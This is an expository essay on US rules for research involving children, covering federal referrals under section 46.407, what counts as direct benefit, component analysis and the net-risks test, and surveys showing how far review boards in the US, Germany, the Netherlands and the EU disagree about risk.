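For drug trials that HHS also funds, one panel serves both FDA and OHRP. The agencies' draft guidance, *Research Involving Children as Subjects and Not Otherwise Approvable by an IRB* (2023), has the panel's members vote instead of writing separate opinions. The Commissioner of Food and Drugs decides first, and then the Assistant Secretary does.

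A refusal by HHS ends the study at every site. One board's referral can therefore stop a trial that every other board has approved.

### Twenty-two referrals in twenty years

*Overcoming burdens* counts 22 referrals between 1991 and 2010, of which 17 involved healthy children. The government approved six and disapproved four. The other 12 ended without a decision. In four of those, the board reconsidered and found that the research fit an ordinary category. In six, the investigator gave up, sometimes partly because of the delay, and in two the site withdrew from a larger trial.

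Only seven of the referrals came after the current system began in 2005, and three of those received approval. The median wait was 10.2 months for approval with conditions, and another 7.75 months for final approval. These medians probably come from the three approved studies alone, so they are a rough guide at best.

The FDA lists five referrals that reached a public meeting of its advisers between 2004 and 2017. The last concerned a trial of two drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The board's minutes are from March 9 (FDA, 2017), and the panel met ten weeks later, on May 18, so the early stages can move quickly.

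### The smallpox vaccine trial

In 2002, when the government feared a terrorist attack with smallpox, researchers proposed testing an old vaccine called Dryvax on children aged two to five. *In a nutshell* (2002) reports that the study was planned for 40 children in Los Angeles and Cincinnati. Some would get the full-strength vaccine and others a diluted dose.

Three boards reviewed the protocol. According to Relias Media's *IRB review of smallpox vaccine study receives national public scrutiny*, two approved it, while the third narrowly voted against approval and moved to refer it. HHS asked for public comment on October 31 and published the opinions of ten experts.

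The trial's category depended largely on the chance of an attack. One of the experts quoted by the Institute of Medicine asked whether it was "a fantastically remote possibility or a real threat". If the threat was real, the vaccine might benefit the children who received it. If it was remote, the trial had to meet the conditions of section 46.406. The referring board thought the trial failed them, because it judged the risk to be more than a minor increase and did not expect the trial to reveal anything new about a condition the children had. SACHRP's later reading would hardly have helped, because it let healthy preschoolers into vaccine studies only for common diseases or where they faced a high risk. Boards that agreed about the vaccine's side effects could still have disagreed about the category, because they also had to estimate the danger of terrorism.

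The government answered in OHRP and FDA's *Secretary's and Commissioner's Determinations on the Clinical Investigation* (2003), dated January 24, 12 weeks after the call for comments. The trial did not go ahead.

### Bone marrow donors and the upper limit

A later referral raised the question of whether section 46.407 has any limit on risk. Wendler (2013), in *Do U.S. Regulations Allow More than Minor Increase over Minimal Risk Pediatric Research?*, describes a trial in which healthy children would donate bone marrow to a sick sibling. The donors would first receive G-CSF, a drug that increases the number of stem cells doctors can collect. In December 2008 the federal panel found that this posed more than a minor increase over minimal risk to the donors.

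One panel member argued that such a risk was excessive and therefore contrary to the "sound ethical principles" that the section requires. Others answered that the section does not rule out any particular level of risk. The panel recommended approval, reasoning that the donors might benefit psychologically from helping a sibling.

Wendler begins with the text of section 46.407, which does not mention a maximum risk. OHRP and SACHRP both pointed out this omission. The omission does not prove that the drafters wanted to allow high risks, since the section is also needed for lower-risk studies, such as those that expose healthy children to a minor increase over minimal risk.

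Wendler then considers whether the phrase "sound ethical principles" sets the missing limit. He thinks the soundest principle in research with children is that they should not face high risks without a chance of benefit, and the Institute of Medicine and SACHRP's predecessor both took the rules to include a limit. But people disagree about what is ethically sound. Some would forbid any risk without a clinical benefit, while a utilitarian might accept a very high risk if enough future patients benefited. Because each panel can interpret the phrase according to its own ethics, it does not reliably protect children. On Wendler's account, the rules do not clearly forbid more than a minor increase.

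He knew of no child whom this gap had harmed, but he wanted to close it before someone was hurt, especially as the government was then considering anthrax vaccine trials that might enroll thousands of children. He proposed limiting the risk allowed under section 46.407 to a minor increase over minimal risk, except when teenagers understand the study and agree to take part, or when a study's indirect benefits to the child, like those the panel saw for the donors, justify the risk. He rejected a new, higher risk category because boards already struggle to apply the existing two.

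The exception for indirect benefits is weaker. Wendler admits that psychological benefits are hard to verify and that researchers could abuse them. Almost any child might feel good about helping someone, so a panel would need a strict test to keep the exception from making the limit meaningless. Saving a sibling's life is at least a more concrete goal than advancing medicine.

### How a rare exception affects ordinary decisions

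Few referrals reach the Secretary, but the prospect of one can influence what researchers propose and how boards classify it. Participants in the consensus conference behind *Overcoming burdens* feared that investigators avoid studies likely to need a referral because they can lose funding and staff during the wait. They also thought that boards spend too long perfecting their paperwork because they expect close scrutiny from OHRP. By one estimate, local review takes about two-thirds of the total time and federal review only a third. The conference report acknowledges that most of these concerns rest on investigators' opinions and that there is little data to test them.

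The delay caused by referral also gives a board that favors a study a reason to find an ordinary category for it. The board can call the risk minimal, or decide that the children have a condition. Four of the 22 referrals ended when boards changed their minds in this way, as did the planned referral of the diabetes trial. These changes may well have been correct; the glucose drink, for example, was much like a soft drink. But we cannot tell from a board's final classification whether the board changed its mind because of the evidence or to avoid months of delay.

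Boards also get little practice, since there is only about one referral a year and most boards will never make one. Celia Fisher, who directed Fordham University's Center for Ethics Education, said in Relias Media's *Committee looking at 407 review process* that some boards did not realize they had to explain in writing why a study failed each of the other categories. Boards also have few federal decisions to learn from, and the conference participants wanted OHRP to publish short summaries that boards could use like case law. The 2023 draft guidance would let officials rely on an earlier review when a new study is similar enough, though they expect to do this rarely.

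## The prospect of direct benefit

Section 46.405 weighs risk against benefit instead of setting a fixed limit, so a board can use it to approve a procedure too risky for section 46.406 if the procedure might help the child. For example, a board could approve an experimental cancer drug that might kill some of the children who take it, provided the drug gave them a good enough chance of surviving.

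The rule, HHS's *45 CFR Sec. 46.405*, requires that the expected benefit to the children justify the risk, and that the balance between the two be "at least as favorable to the subjects" as that of the available alternatives. Suppose a new leukemia drug would put half of the children into remission but damage some of their hearts. If the disease is otherwise fatal, the benefit probably justifies the risk. But if an existing drug puts 80% into remission and does no more harm, the board must reject the trial, because the children would do better on the existing drug.

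The Institute of Medicine thought that when a child has a grim outlook and no standard treatments left, the prospect of benefit from a drug could arguably be reasonable in relation to the risks, even while researchers were still testing whether the drug works in adults.

### What depends on the word "benefit"

A mistake about benefit can expose children to far more danger than a mistake about the level of risk. A board that classifies a minor increase over minimal risk as minimal exposes children to slightly more risk than the rules intend. But if the board wrongly finds a prospect of direct benefit, the fixed limit on risk no longer applies, and the board weighs the risk against a benefit that does not exist.

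The extra conditions of section 46.406 also no longer apply, and sometimes the child's assent is not required. No other finding by a board changes so many conditions at once.

### Which benefits are direct

The Institute of Medicine defines a direct benefit as a tangible good outcome for the individual, such as a cure, relief from pain or greater mobility. The FDA's *Ethical Considerations for Clinical Investigations of Medical Products Involving Children* (2022), a draft guidance for companies and review boards, adds that the benefit should come from the drug or device under study, so a physical exam included in the trial does not count.

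Children can also gain from a study by seeing doctors more often, meeting others with the same illness, or receiving counseling or money. The Institute of Medicine calls these benefits collateral and would leave them out when weighing a study's risks against its benefits, and federal guidance excludes payment. Even so, many of the review board chairs whom Shah and colleagues surveyed counted counseling as a direct benefit, and a few counted payment.

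Counseling can be a direct benefit if the study is testing counseling. In a drug trial it is an extra, because researchers could offer it without giving anyone the drug. If extras counted as direct benefits, a company could justify testing a riskier drug by adding more of them.

Knowledge that helps future patients matters under sections 46.406 and 46.407, but it cannot satisfy section 46.405 because it benefits people other than the participants. Supporters of a study sometimes treat it as a benefit to participants. *The Ethics of Sham Surgery in Parkinson's Disease* discusses trials that compared a transplant of fetal tissue with a fake operation, which some adults received. Defenders of the trials said participants benefited from free standard treatment and from the chance to contribute to progress against a disease they cared about. In the ethicist Nancy King's classification, these are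 only collateral benefits.

The FDA has also struggled to draw this line. In 2001 it cited increased monitoring and care as evidence that children benefit directly from placebo-controlled trials, even if they never receive the drug. Its pediatric ethics subcommittee rejected this "inclusion benefit" in 2008. In the Federal Register notice of its 2013 rule, the FDA agreed with the subcommittee and said readers had misinterpreted the 2001 statement, though that statement is hard to read any other way.

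Section 46.405 also covers monitoring procedures that are likely to contribute to the child's well-being. For example, a new way of measuring blood sugar might spare a diabetic child some discomfort. That benefit can justify the risks of the new monitor, but not the risks of an experimental drug the child takes at the same time.

### How good the prospect has to be

Showing a prospect of benefit requires much less evidence than proving that a treatment works. According to the FDA, the evidence can come from adults with the same disease, from animals, or from a drug's effect on a biological marker linked to the cause of the disease. For illnesses that occur only in childhood, animal or laboratory results may be the only evidence available.

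The dose and the length of treatment must also be enough to help. Researchers often give children a single dose of a drug to measure how quickly the body absorbs and removes it. The FDA considers most such studies too short to offer any benefit, so their risk has to qualify as a minor increase over minimal risk.

This requirement can make a safer study harder to approve than a more dangerous one. Researchers normally start with a low dose for safety, but a dose too low to help offers no prospect of direct benefit. If even the low dose carries more than a minor increase in risk, a board could approve a higher, more dangerous dose but have no power to approve the lower one. The rule still makes sense if the aim is to avoid exposing children to danger for nothing.

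Companies plan for this finding. The Pediatric Inclusion Alliance's *Demystifying the Nonclinical Elements For Determining “Prospect of Direct Benefit”* (2026) is a guide from a group that wants children to join trials as early as possible. It advises companies to gather evidence on how likely, large and lasting the benefit would be. If a treatment targets the liver, which grows throughout childhood, researchers may need to follow treated mice long enough to represent years or even decades of human life. The guide also notes that an animal model with both visible symptoms and a measurable biological marker gives a company two ways to show a benefit. This is reasonable scientific advice, but nobody has the same incentive to prepare the case against a benefit.

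### Component analysis

Almost every trial that might help a child also includes procedures with no benefit to the child. *Does benefit justify research with children?* gives the example of a trial of a new painkiller for children with cancer, in which the researchers might also order scans that have no bearing on the children's care. Component analysis requires a board to judge such procedures separately from the drug.

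Suppose researchers want to test a drug for an inherited liver disease that has no effective treatment. Half of the children receive the drug through a vein every week, and the other half receive salt water as a placebo. Every child also has one liver biopsy, in which a doctor removes a small piece of the liver with a needle. The biopsy is purely for research. Using the FDA's views on each kind of procedure, a board might reach these results:

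| Component | Might it help the child? | Level of risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug infusions | Yes | More than a minor increase | Approvable under 46.405 if they pass both tests |
| Placebo infusions through an arm vein | No | At most a minor increase, with suitable safeguards | Approvable under 46.404 or 46.406 |
| Liver biopsy | No | More than a minor increase | Not approvable without a federal referral |

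The board cannot approve the protocol as it stands. The researchers could drop the biopsy or study tissue from biopsies that the children's doctors need anyway, since the FDA does not ask boards to evaluate routine care as research.

A single detail can change the result. The FDA notes that one muscle biopsy has often counted as only a minor increase over minimal risk, so a similar trial in a muscle disease might go ahead. But the placebo infusions would exceed that level of risk if they required a central line, a tube that runs into a large vein near the heart. The line would expose a child receiving salt water to risk without the possible benefit of the drug. A central line was at issue in the Duchenne trial that a board referred to the FDA in 2017.

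A board that judged the liver trial as a whole could miss the problem with the biopsy. Imagine that it could score every harm and benefit on one scale, which no real board can do. The drug's benefits are worth 12 points and its risks cost 4, so each child who receives it gains 8. The biopsy costs every child 3. If we ignore the small risks of the placebo infusions, the results are:

- Children on the drug gain 8 and lose 3, so they end up 5 points ahead.
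- Children on the placebo lose 3.
- The average child ends up 1 point ahead.

On average the study benefits its subjects, and a board might approve it for that reason. The board would then be using the drug's benefit to justify the risk of a biopsy that is not needed to give the drug. The children on the drug would be better off without the biopsy, and those on the placebo undergo it with no benefit.

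Not every board has accepted this method. The Institute of Medicine quotes one that referred a protocol to the government and argued that rating individual procedures did little to help assess the overall risk. The objection has merit, because several small risks can add up to a large one. The Institute, like the National Commission, called for judging the procedures both separately and together. The wording of the regulations favors this approach, since sections 46.405 and 46.406 refer to the risk of "an intervention or procedure" rather than the risk of a study.

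### Dual-track assessment and the net-risks test

Ethicists disagree about how boards should judge the separate procedures. Charles Weijer and Paul Miller think boards should first sort them into therapeutic and nontherapeutic. *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* sets out the conditions Weijer and Miller place on each kind.

A therapeutic procedure is one that researchers reasonably believe may help the participant. It must satisfy clinical equipoise, meaning that expert practitioners honestly disagree about which treatment is better. It must be consistent with competent care, and its risks must be reasonable in relation to its benefits for the participant. For a nontherapeutic procedure, researchers must keep the risks as low as sound science allows, and the knowledge they expect to gain must justify those risks. If the participants are children, the risks of a nontherapeutic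 procedure can be no more than a minor increase over minimal risk.

David Wendler and Franklin Miller call this dual-track assessment. They object that the line between therapeutic and nontherapeutic procedures is unclear, and that relying on it can block valuable research with acceptable risks. They propose a net-risks test that drops the distinction. A board compares each procedure with the alternatives available to the child and asks whether the procedure would leave the child worse off. Any risk that isn't offset by a benefit to the child is a net risk, which must be low enough and justified by the value of the research.

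The two methods agree about the liver biopsy. Weijer and Paul Miller would classify it as nontherapeutic and find it too risky. The net-risks test compares the biopsy with not having one, so all of its risk counts as net risk.

Dual-track assessment and the net-risks test can disagree about using a placebo when an effective treatment exists. Suppose researchers want to compare a new hay fever pill with a placebo for two weeks, and the children must stop taking an antihistamine that works. The trial fails dual-track assessment because no expert thinks a placebo is as good as the antihistamine, so there is no equipoise. Under the net-risks test, a board would consider that the children on the placebo lose two weeks of relief from sneezing and itchy eyes, and it could accept that loss if the study was valuable enough.

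This disagreement comes from different views of what a doctor who runs a trial owes the participants. Benjamin Freedman, who introduced the idea of clinical equipoise, and his colleagues argued that such a doctor still has a duty to treat the participants, and so may not give them care known to be inferior. Franklin Miller and others reply that researchers have a different job from doctors, and may sometimes withhold an effective treatment under strict conditions if they need a placebo to get a reliable answer. If the new pill and the antihistamine did equally well in a trial with no placebo group, for instance, it might be unclear whether both had worked or whether there was little pollen that month.

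The net-risks answer seems more sensible for hay fever. Both sides would allow a research blood draw that hurts a child a little and doesn't benefit the child, so it would be strange to forbid two weeks of sneezing on principle. But the test also gives review boards a harder task. *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* points out that a doctor treating a patient can reject any procedure with a net risk, whereas a board must estimate how large the net risk is. The board must then decide whether that risk is small enough, and boards already disagree on this kind of judgment when they interpret the word "minor".

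Either method is probably better than judging a study as a whole. *The Merits of Procedure-Level Risk-Benefit Assessment* argues that both are more useful than the conventional approach for finding risks not offset by any benefit to the participants.

The FDA's position combines elements of the two. It uses the term "component analysis", but in the 2013 Federal Register notice it accepted that a trial may withhold an effective treatment if doing so adds no more than a minor increase over minimal risk. The hay fever trial could therefore pass.

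### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's 2022 draft covers much of this in one document. It also warns against changing a child's care just to get a procedure into a lower risk category. For example, if doctors normally sedate children for a procedure, researchers should not withhold sedation to make it look less risky. The FDA took this advice from its ethics subcommittee, which had discussed sedation in 2015.

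In its April 2023 comments to the Secretary, SACHRP welcomed the discussion of component analysis but noted that many sponsors and investigators did not know the method. The term does not appear in Subpart D, and boards that rarely review trials with children could be confused too.

The committee also asked the FDA to tighten the definition of direct benefit by making clear that the benefit must be clinical and that researchers must justify any substitute measure, such as a laboratory result that stands in for recovery. It wanted the guidance to state that the closer attention children receive through extra monitoring and frequent visits is not a direct benefit.

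SACHRP thought the draft might lead some readers to conclude that using a placebo always means withholding treatment. In some trials, every child continues an effective treatment, and half also receive the new drug while the other half receive a placebo. The board has much less to weigh in these trials because no child loses an effective treatment. SACHRP asked for more worked examples of such designs.

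The FDA does not appear to have finalized the guidance by late 2026. In May 2026, its *Pediatric Ethics* page still listed the document as a draft, more than three and a half years after its release. The FDA marks the draft "Not for implementation", and even a final version would only make recommendations. Component analysis does not depend on the guidance, because the FDA endorsed the method in 2013, but boards are still waiting for the extra examples and the clearer definition of direct benefit. SACHRP also recommended that OHRP consider writing its own guidance for research the FDA does not regulate, which includes most behavioral and educational studies with children.

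## How far review boards disagree

Under the federal rules, each board decides how risky a procedure is, which children have a condition and what counts as a direct benefit. Shah and colleagues' telephone survey, conducted between May and August 2002, is still the most detailed evidence of how much boards differ in these decisions.

### The 2002 survey

The researchers started with 262 boards: 154 at children's hospitals and the pediatric departments of medical schools, 37 independent boards, and 71 chosen at random from the federal list. Four had closed, and 34 did not qualify because they had reviewed no research with children in 2000, or fewer than ten studies of any kind, or had a chair with less than a year's experience. Of the remaining 224 chairs, 12 declined, 24 were never available by phone, and 188 took part, a response rate of 84%.

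The chairs surveyed should have known the rules, since 91 percent called themselves very or moderately familiar with the federal regulations on research with children, and 44 were pediatricians. The sample also leaned toward institutions that treat many children, so chairs of more typical boards might have disagreed even more.

The interviewers described 11 cases and asked the chairs to put each in a risk category. In ten, a healthy 11-year-old would undergo a procedure purely for research. The eleventh involved ill children who had already had many lumbar punctures. The interviewers didn't define minimal risk, because they assumed the chairs knew the definition.

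The last column of the table gives the agreement rate, the chance that two chairs drawn at random chose the same category. It is calculated from the published counts and leaves out the chairs who chose no category, who numbered between 2 and 15 in each case.

| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single blood draw | 152 | 32 | 2 | 70% |
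| MRI scan without sedation | 90 | 66 | 17 | 43% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 83 | 55 | 36 | 37% |
| Allergy skin test | 43 | 81 | 51 | 36% |
| Weekly blood draw for six months | 28 | 96 | 60 | 40% |
| Electromyography (recording the electrical activity of muscles) | 17 | 83 | 77 | 42% |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 13 | 56 | 111 | 48% |
| First test in children of a drug found safe in 500 adults | 9 | 43 | 122 | 56% |
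| Lumbar puncture with sedation | 6 | 23 | 154 | 73% |
| Lumbar puncture without sedation | 4 | 30 | 147 | 69% |
| The same, in ill children used to it | 11 | 60 | 105 | 48% |

Of the 175 chairs who chose a category for the skin test, about 24.6% said minimal risk, 46.3% a minor increase and 29.1% more than a minor increase. The chance that two random chairs both said minimal risk is 24.6% squared, or about 6.0%. The chance is 21.4% for the middle category and 8.5% for the highest, so two random chairs would agree about 36% of the time. If the chairs had been spread evenly over the three categories, the rate would have been 33%. In about one pair in seven, one chair would call the test minimal risk and the other would call it more than a minor increase.

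Chairs agreed most about the blood draw and the lumbar punctures in healthy children, which most of them considered clearly low or high risk. They agreed least about procedures near a threshold, such as skin tests. A category system can therefore look reliable when tested on easy cases, and a survey with more blood draws and fewer skin tests would have found more agreement.

Two chairs agreed about 51% of the time, averaged over all 11 cases. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance, because "more than a minor increase" was a popular answer throughout. Chairs who picked categories at random, regardless of the procedure, in the proportions seen across the whole survey would have agreed about 36% of the time. The actual rate was a little under a quarter of the way from 36% to perfect agreement.

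### What this would do to a study at several sites

Shah and colleagues treat a minor increase over minimal risk as the most that a board can approve without a prospect of direct benefit. Of the 175 chairs, 124 put the skin test within that limit. If a study needs approval from five boards, and each board decides as its randomly chosen chair would, the chance that all five would put the skin test within the limit is (124/175)⁵, or about 18%. The chance is about 60% for the MRI scan and 6% for electromyography.

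Even these figures may be too generous, because the children were healthy. The Institute of Medicine points out that healthy controls with no condition and no prospect of benefit may be exposed to no more than minimal risk. Shah and colleagues report that 66% of chairs judged skin testing safe enough for a board to approve, but the figure falls to 23% if the middle category is closed to these children.

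The five-board calculation then gives a much lower chance of agreement. The chance that five chairs would all call the skin test minimal risk is less than 0.1%. For the single blood draw, which the chairs agreed was the safest procedure, it is about 36%.

Some healthy children have a condition in the Institute's sense, such as a high risk of diabetes, and the first set of figures applies to them. The survey didn't specify whether the imaginary 11-year-old had such a condition. The chairs also rated only the risk, so we don't know how many would have refused the study.

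### Benefits, and which chairs gave which answers

The interviewers also asked the chairs what they would count when deciding whether a study offered a prospect of direct benefit. Of the 188 chairs, 113 said they would count psychological counseling unrelated to the research, 94 would count extra medical care, such as free examinations or medicines, and 19 would count payment. Federal guidance excludes payment, so those 19 answers were mistakes. The answers about counseling and medical care are harder to fault, because the regulation does not define "direct".

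Shah and colleagues then looked for characteristics that predicted a chair's answers. Chairs aged 60 or over tended to choose lower risk categories than chairs under 50 for four of the procedures. For the single blood draw, their odds of choosing a lower category were almost six times as high. For the blood draw, electromyography and the survey of sexual activity, chairs who said they relied a great deal on the federal definition of minimal risk tended to choose higher categories than those who hardly used it. Chairs of independent boards were more likely than others to count payment as a benefit.

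Several factors that ought to matter made no detectable difference, including the chair's profession, sex and years of experience on a board, how many studies the board reviewed each year, how many of those involved children, and whether the board had a pediatrician.

The positive findings are shaky. The estimate for older chairs and the blood draw has a 95% confidence interval of 1.26 to 27, so the true effect could be slight or very large. The researchers examined about ten characteristics and 14 questions. If they tested all 140 combinations, about seven would be significant by chance at the usual threshold, and they list eight. But the four results for age all point the same way, as do the three for reliance on the definition. That is more consistent than chance would usually produce, though a chair who is lenient about one procedure is probably lenient about others.

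The chairs who relied most on the definition gave higher ratings. If this result holds up, it conflicts with Shah and colleagues' belief that many chairs were stricter than the definition required, because relying on the definition should then have led to lower ratings.

### How well the survey holds up

The survey asked board chairs, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a chair's view may differ from what the board would decide at a meeting. They also acknowledge that some boards rely on particular members to classify risk. The Institute of Medicine adds that the chairs might have agreed more if asked about real protocols, and that some may have given the answer they thought others would give.

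This limitation could matter a great deal. If every board had nine members who voted independently, and 71% of all board members, like 71% of the chairs, would place the skin test at or below a minor increase, then a majority would do so on about 91% of boards. Two random chairs would agree about 59% of the time, but two random boards would agree about 84% of the time, because majority voting reduces the effect of unusual opinions. Real members do not vote independently. They hear each other's arguments, defer to the chair or to the one pediatrician in the room, and pick up the habits of their institution, all of which would make boards agree less often. The true rate of agreement between boards could be anywhere from 59% to 84%, or lower if discussion reinforces local habits.

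The Institute also complained that the survey did not establish how much experience the chairs had with protocols involving children. That is only partly fair, since Shah and colleagues did record how many such studies each board reviewed and found that it made no difference. (The Institute's own summary of the results has two slips. It gives 29% as the share of chairs who rated the sexual activity survey more than a minor increase, when the right figure is 19%, and it describes the weekly blood draws as lasting six weeks instead of six months.)

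The claim that many chairs were wrong has a more serious problem. Shah and colleagues offered two examples. In the better known one, 59 percent of chairs said that a drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death posed more than a minor increase over minimal risk. The researchers estimated that one rush-hour car trip carries the same risk, so by their estimate the chairs were forbidding something no more dangerous than ordinary life.

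The car-trip figure cannot be right. A child driven to and from school 180 days a year takes 360 trips, so at a risk of 1 in 100,000 per trip, about one such child in 280 would die on the school run every year. According to the 2005 estimates that Wendler, the survey's principal investigator, published with other colleagues, the drug study is between 17 and 167 times as dangerous as an ordinary car trip for a child under 15.

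The 111 chairs who rated the drug study highest therefore have a respectable case. *The moral limits of medical research with children* (Westra, 2011), a Dutch thesis that proposes a numerical definition of minimal risk, would also support them. One of its conditions is that the chance of serious harm be below one in a million, and the chance in the drug study is ten times that. The rating of the 13 chairs who called the study minimal risk is harder to defend, unless they were thinking of a year of car travel instead of a single trip.

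Only 7% of chairs thought the drug study's risks were level with those of daily life. Shah and colleagues also asked how 37% could find the risks similar to those of daily life while 59% found them significantly greater, but most of that 37% had called the study a minor increase over minimal risk, meaning that they thought its risks were slightly greater than those of daily life.

Their other example was the allergy skin test, which they called routine and said 70% of chairs had wrongly placed above minimal risk. Skin tests are routine for children who may have an allergy, but a healthy child's checkup does not normally include one. The uniform reading of minimal risk, which they favor, uses healthy children as the baseline.

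If each case has one right answer, at least 94 of the 175 chairs who classified the skin test still got it wrong, as did at least 69 of the 180 who classified the drug study. Shah and colleagues concede that their data cannot identify which chairs were wrong. The bad car-trip figure undermines most of the case that chairs are too strict, but it doesn't affect the finding that they disagree.

Agreement among chairs doesn't show that they are right, either. Four in five thought a blood draw posed minimal risk to an 11-year-old, and they may well be correct. But Westra also reports on a study of healthy children up to the age of two, in which 49% showed moderate or high discomfort during a blood draw. Under the thesis's proposed standard, a procedure is no longer a minimal burden if more than a quarter of children find it considerably uncomfortable. Boards that assumed blood draws were also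 minimal risk for toddlers could therefore all agree and still be wrong.

### An older survey, before the rules took effect

Disagreement of this kind predates the regulations. *Assessment of risk in research on children* (Janofsky and Starfield, 1981) reports a survey of pediatric department heads and pediatric research center directors, conducted while the government was still considering its proposed rules. Janofsky and Starfield wanted expert opinion because nobody had good data on how often many common procedures harm children. The respondents thought most of the procedures posed minimal risk or less but rated a few higher, such as puncturing an artery.

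In a survey reported by the Institute of Medicine, 46% of respondents called puncturing the eardrum of a child up to a year old a minor increase over minimal risk, 40% called it more than a minor increase, and 14% called it minimal risk or less. Two respondents chosen at random would therefore agree about 39% of the time, close to the rate for the skin test two decades later. The two surveys asked different people about different procedures, so they can't show a trend, but they offer little evidence that twenty years of practice with the categories produced a shared understanding of them.

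### One protocol, many boards

A better test is to send one real protocol to many boards and compare what they do. Studies run at several hospitals used to provide this test by accident, because each hospital's board had to approve the same protocol.

*Problematic variation in local institutional review of a multicenter genetic epidemiology study* (McWilliams, Hoover-Fong and colleagues, 2003) compared how local review boards handled the same study of cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs. The researchers wrote to the 42 treatment centers taking part, and 31 replied. The boards rated the study's risk anywhere from minimal to high. Seven gave it an expedited review, a quicker procedure for low-risk research, and 24 sent it to the full committee. Fifteen wanted two or more consent forms, and at least one of them wanted four. Ten did not require the children's assent.

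This is stronger evidence than the telephone survey, since real boards were reviewing a real study and knew that their answer would count. It confirms that discussion in committee does not remove the disagreement. The disagreement is harder to quantify, though, because the published summary does not give the number of boards that chose each risk level. The choice between expedited and full review is a poor substitute, since a board may give full review to a study it considers perfectly safe. About half of the boards were also worried about the genetic part of the study, and their views on it may have been less settled than their views on needles.

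*Variation in Institutional Review Board Responses to a Standard, Observational, Pediatric Research Protocol* (Mansbach, Acholonu and colleagues, 2007) describes how 34 boards reviewed a plainer study, which observed children who came to emergency departments. Of these boards, 91% considered it minimal risk. Two boards picked at random would therefore have agreed on the category at least 83% of the time, more often than the chairs did on any procedure in the 2002 survey.

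The boards started from the same risk category but still differed over the other things they have to check. Thirteen approved the study as it stood, 18 approved it with conditions, and three put off a decision. The chance that two of them reached the same outcome is about 43%. The typical site waited 42 days for final approval, and four sites that dropped out said that trouble with the board was part of the reason.

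*Knowledge of Regulations Governing Pediatric Research* (Stroustrup, Kornetsky and Joffe, 2008) reports similar disagreements in research with adolescents. It cites a 1999 comparison in which 11 boards reviewed the same study and disagreed about both its risk and the need for assent. It also cites a 2006 analysis of 69 approved permission and assent forms from three multicenter trials, which found substantial differences over assent and payment.

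Whittle, Shah and colleagues (2004), in *Institutional Review Board Practices Regarding Assent in Pediatric Research*, reported more answers from the same 188 chairs, and these explain the difference over assent. Half of the boards required researchers to use a set method, most often an age limit, to decide which children could give assent. The other half had no set method, and most of those left the decision to the researcher's clinical judgment. Whether a ten-year-old could refuse to take part could therefore depend on the hospital.

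These comparisons may overstate how much boards usually differ, because researchers tend to write up the approval process when it has annoyed them. They also don't measure the effects of the disagreement. Stroustrup, Kornetsky and Joffe say it is unknown whether the variation leaves children poorly protected or holds back ethical research. Delays are easy to count, but an unnecessary risk that happens to hurt nobody doesn't show up in the records.

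### Germany and the Netherlands

Committees under other laws also disagree, so the vagueness of the American wording can't fully explain the disagreement. *Non-therapeutic research with minors* (2004) describes a questionnaire sent to the 49 chairs of German research ethics committees, the local equivalent of review boards. The 29 who replied said whether they would approve each of five realistic research plans, each riskier than the last, in which at least some of the research offered the children no treatment. The chairs generally accepted the research when the risk was low, but the paper found that their decisions "differ widely" once the risk was clearly more than minimal.

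The German survey fills a gap in the American one because it asked chairs whether the research should go ahead, instead of which risk category it belonged in. The chairs disagreed, but 20 of the 49 did not reply, and those who did answered individually, as in the American survey.

DRZE's *Judgement by Chairpersons of German Ethics Commissions Regarding Group Beneficial Research* summarizes Kathrin Radenbach's 2006 dissertation, which covers the same questioning of German chairs. According to the summary, some chairs did not treat minimal risk as essential for research that would help only other children, and were usually willing to approve such a study if the child was positive about taking part. These chairs had replaced the minimal-risk limit with the child's attitude, rather than setting the limit at a different level of risk.

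In the Netherlands, by contrast, one central committee reviews many of the difficult studies. Dutch law allowed research without direct benefit to a child only if the risk and burden were minimal. *Acceptable risks and burdens for children in research without direct benefit* (Westra, Sukhai and colleagues, 2010) examined 165 proposals for such research that the committee reviewed between January 2000 and July 2007. The committee rejected 11 because the risk or burden was more than minimal, and for three of those it gave no other reason.

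The committee approved four other studies, all early-phase drug studies, even though it did not regard their risks or burdens as minimal. On a strict reading of the law, it should have refused them. These four were about a quarter of the 15 studies it found to be over the limit.

With only one committee, researchers cannot look for a more lenient one, and two hospitals cannot get different answers about the same protocol. The Dutch figures show that a single committee can still be inconsistent, by classifying a study one way and then deciding as though it had classified it another way. Westra and colleagues sympathized with the committee's reasons, since the studies were important, but wanted the law to permit such exceptions openly. The numbers are small, and these four approvals came to light only because someone compared the committee's reasoning with its verdicts. An American board in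 the same position could have called the risk minimal, and its records would have shown no inconsistency.

### What has happened since 2020

The newest large comparison comes from the European Union, where a 2014 regulation was meant to make countries assess drug trials in the same way. One country leads the scientific and ethical assessment, and the other countries where the trial will run can add questions and demands. *Paediatric Phase I/II Clinical Trial Assessments Under the New EU Clinical Trial Regulation* (Fankhauser, Ligas and colleagues, 2026) uses confidential files to study 55 early trials in children, all of them authorized, that were submitted between January 2022 and July 2024.

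The median number of points that the leading country raised per application ranged from 5.5 to 26 across countries. Countries commenting on a trial led by another country added between 0 and 25 points.

Most of the points were easy for the researchers to address, but some concerned whether the trial should happen yet. In 20 of the 55 applications, at least one country questioned the evidence behind the trial. Regulators told Fankhauser and colleagues that some of them want solid results from adult trials or studies in young animals before they will consider a trial in children, while others judge each case separately. In 11 of 12 early trials that were mainly for adults but also admitted younger people, at least one country questioned, refused or wanted to delay the inclusion of adolescents.

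The comparison has limits that the researchers mostly acknowledge. The system was new, and each country had led only a few trials. The leading countries also handled different applications, so one that asked 26 questions may have received weaker protocols. Question counts also don't measure disagreement about risk, since a thorough reviewer and a relaxed one may reach the same verdict. Of the 160 trials in children that the researchers screened, 145 received authorization. The study is good evidence that common rules have not produced common habits of review, but much weaker evidence on whether two countries would put the same procedure in the same risk category.

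*Ranking Research Methodology by Risk* (Kolstoe, Durning and colleagues, 2023) addresses the question indirectly. In this study, 283 ethics committee members and researchers, mostly in Britain and Australasia, scored 31 types of study from 1 to 10 for risk. They rated early drug trials and psychiatric treatment studies highest. Researchers and committee members ranked the types in much the same order, as did people in different regions.

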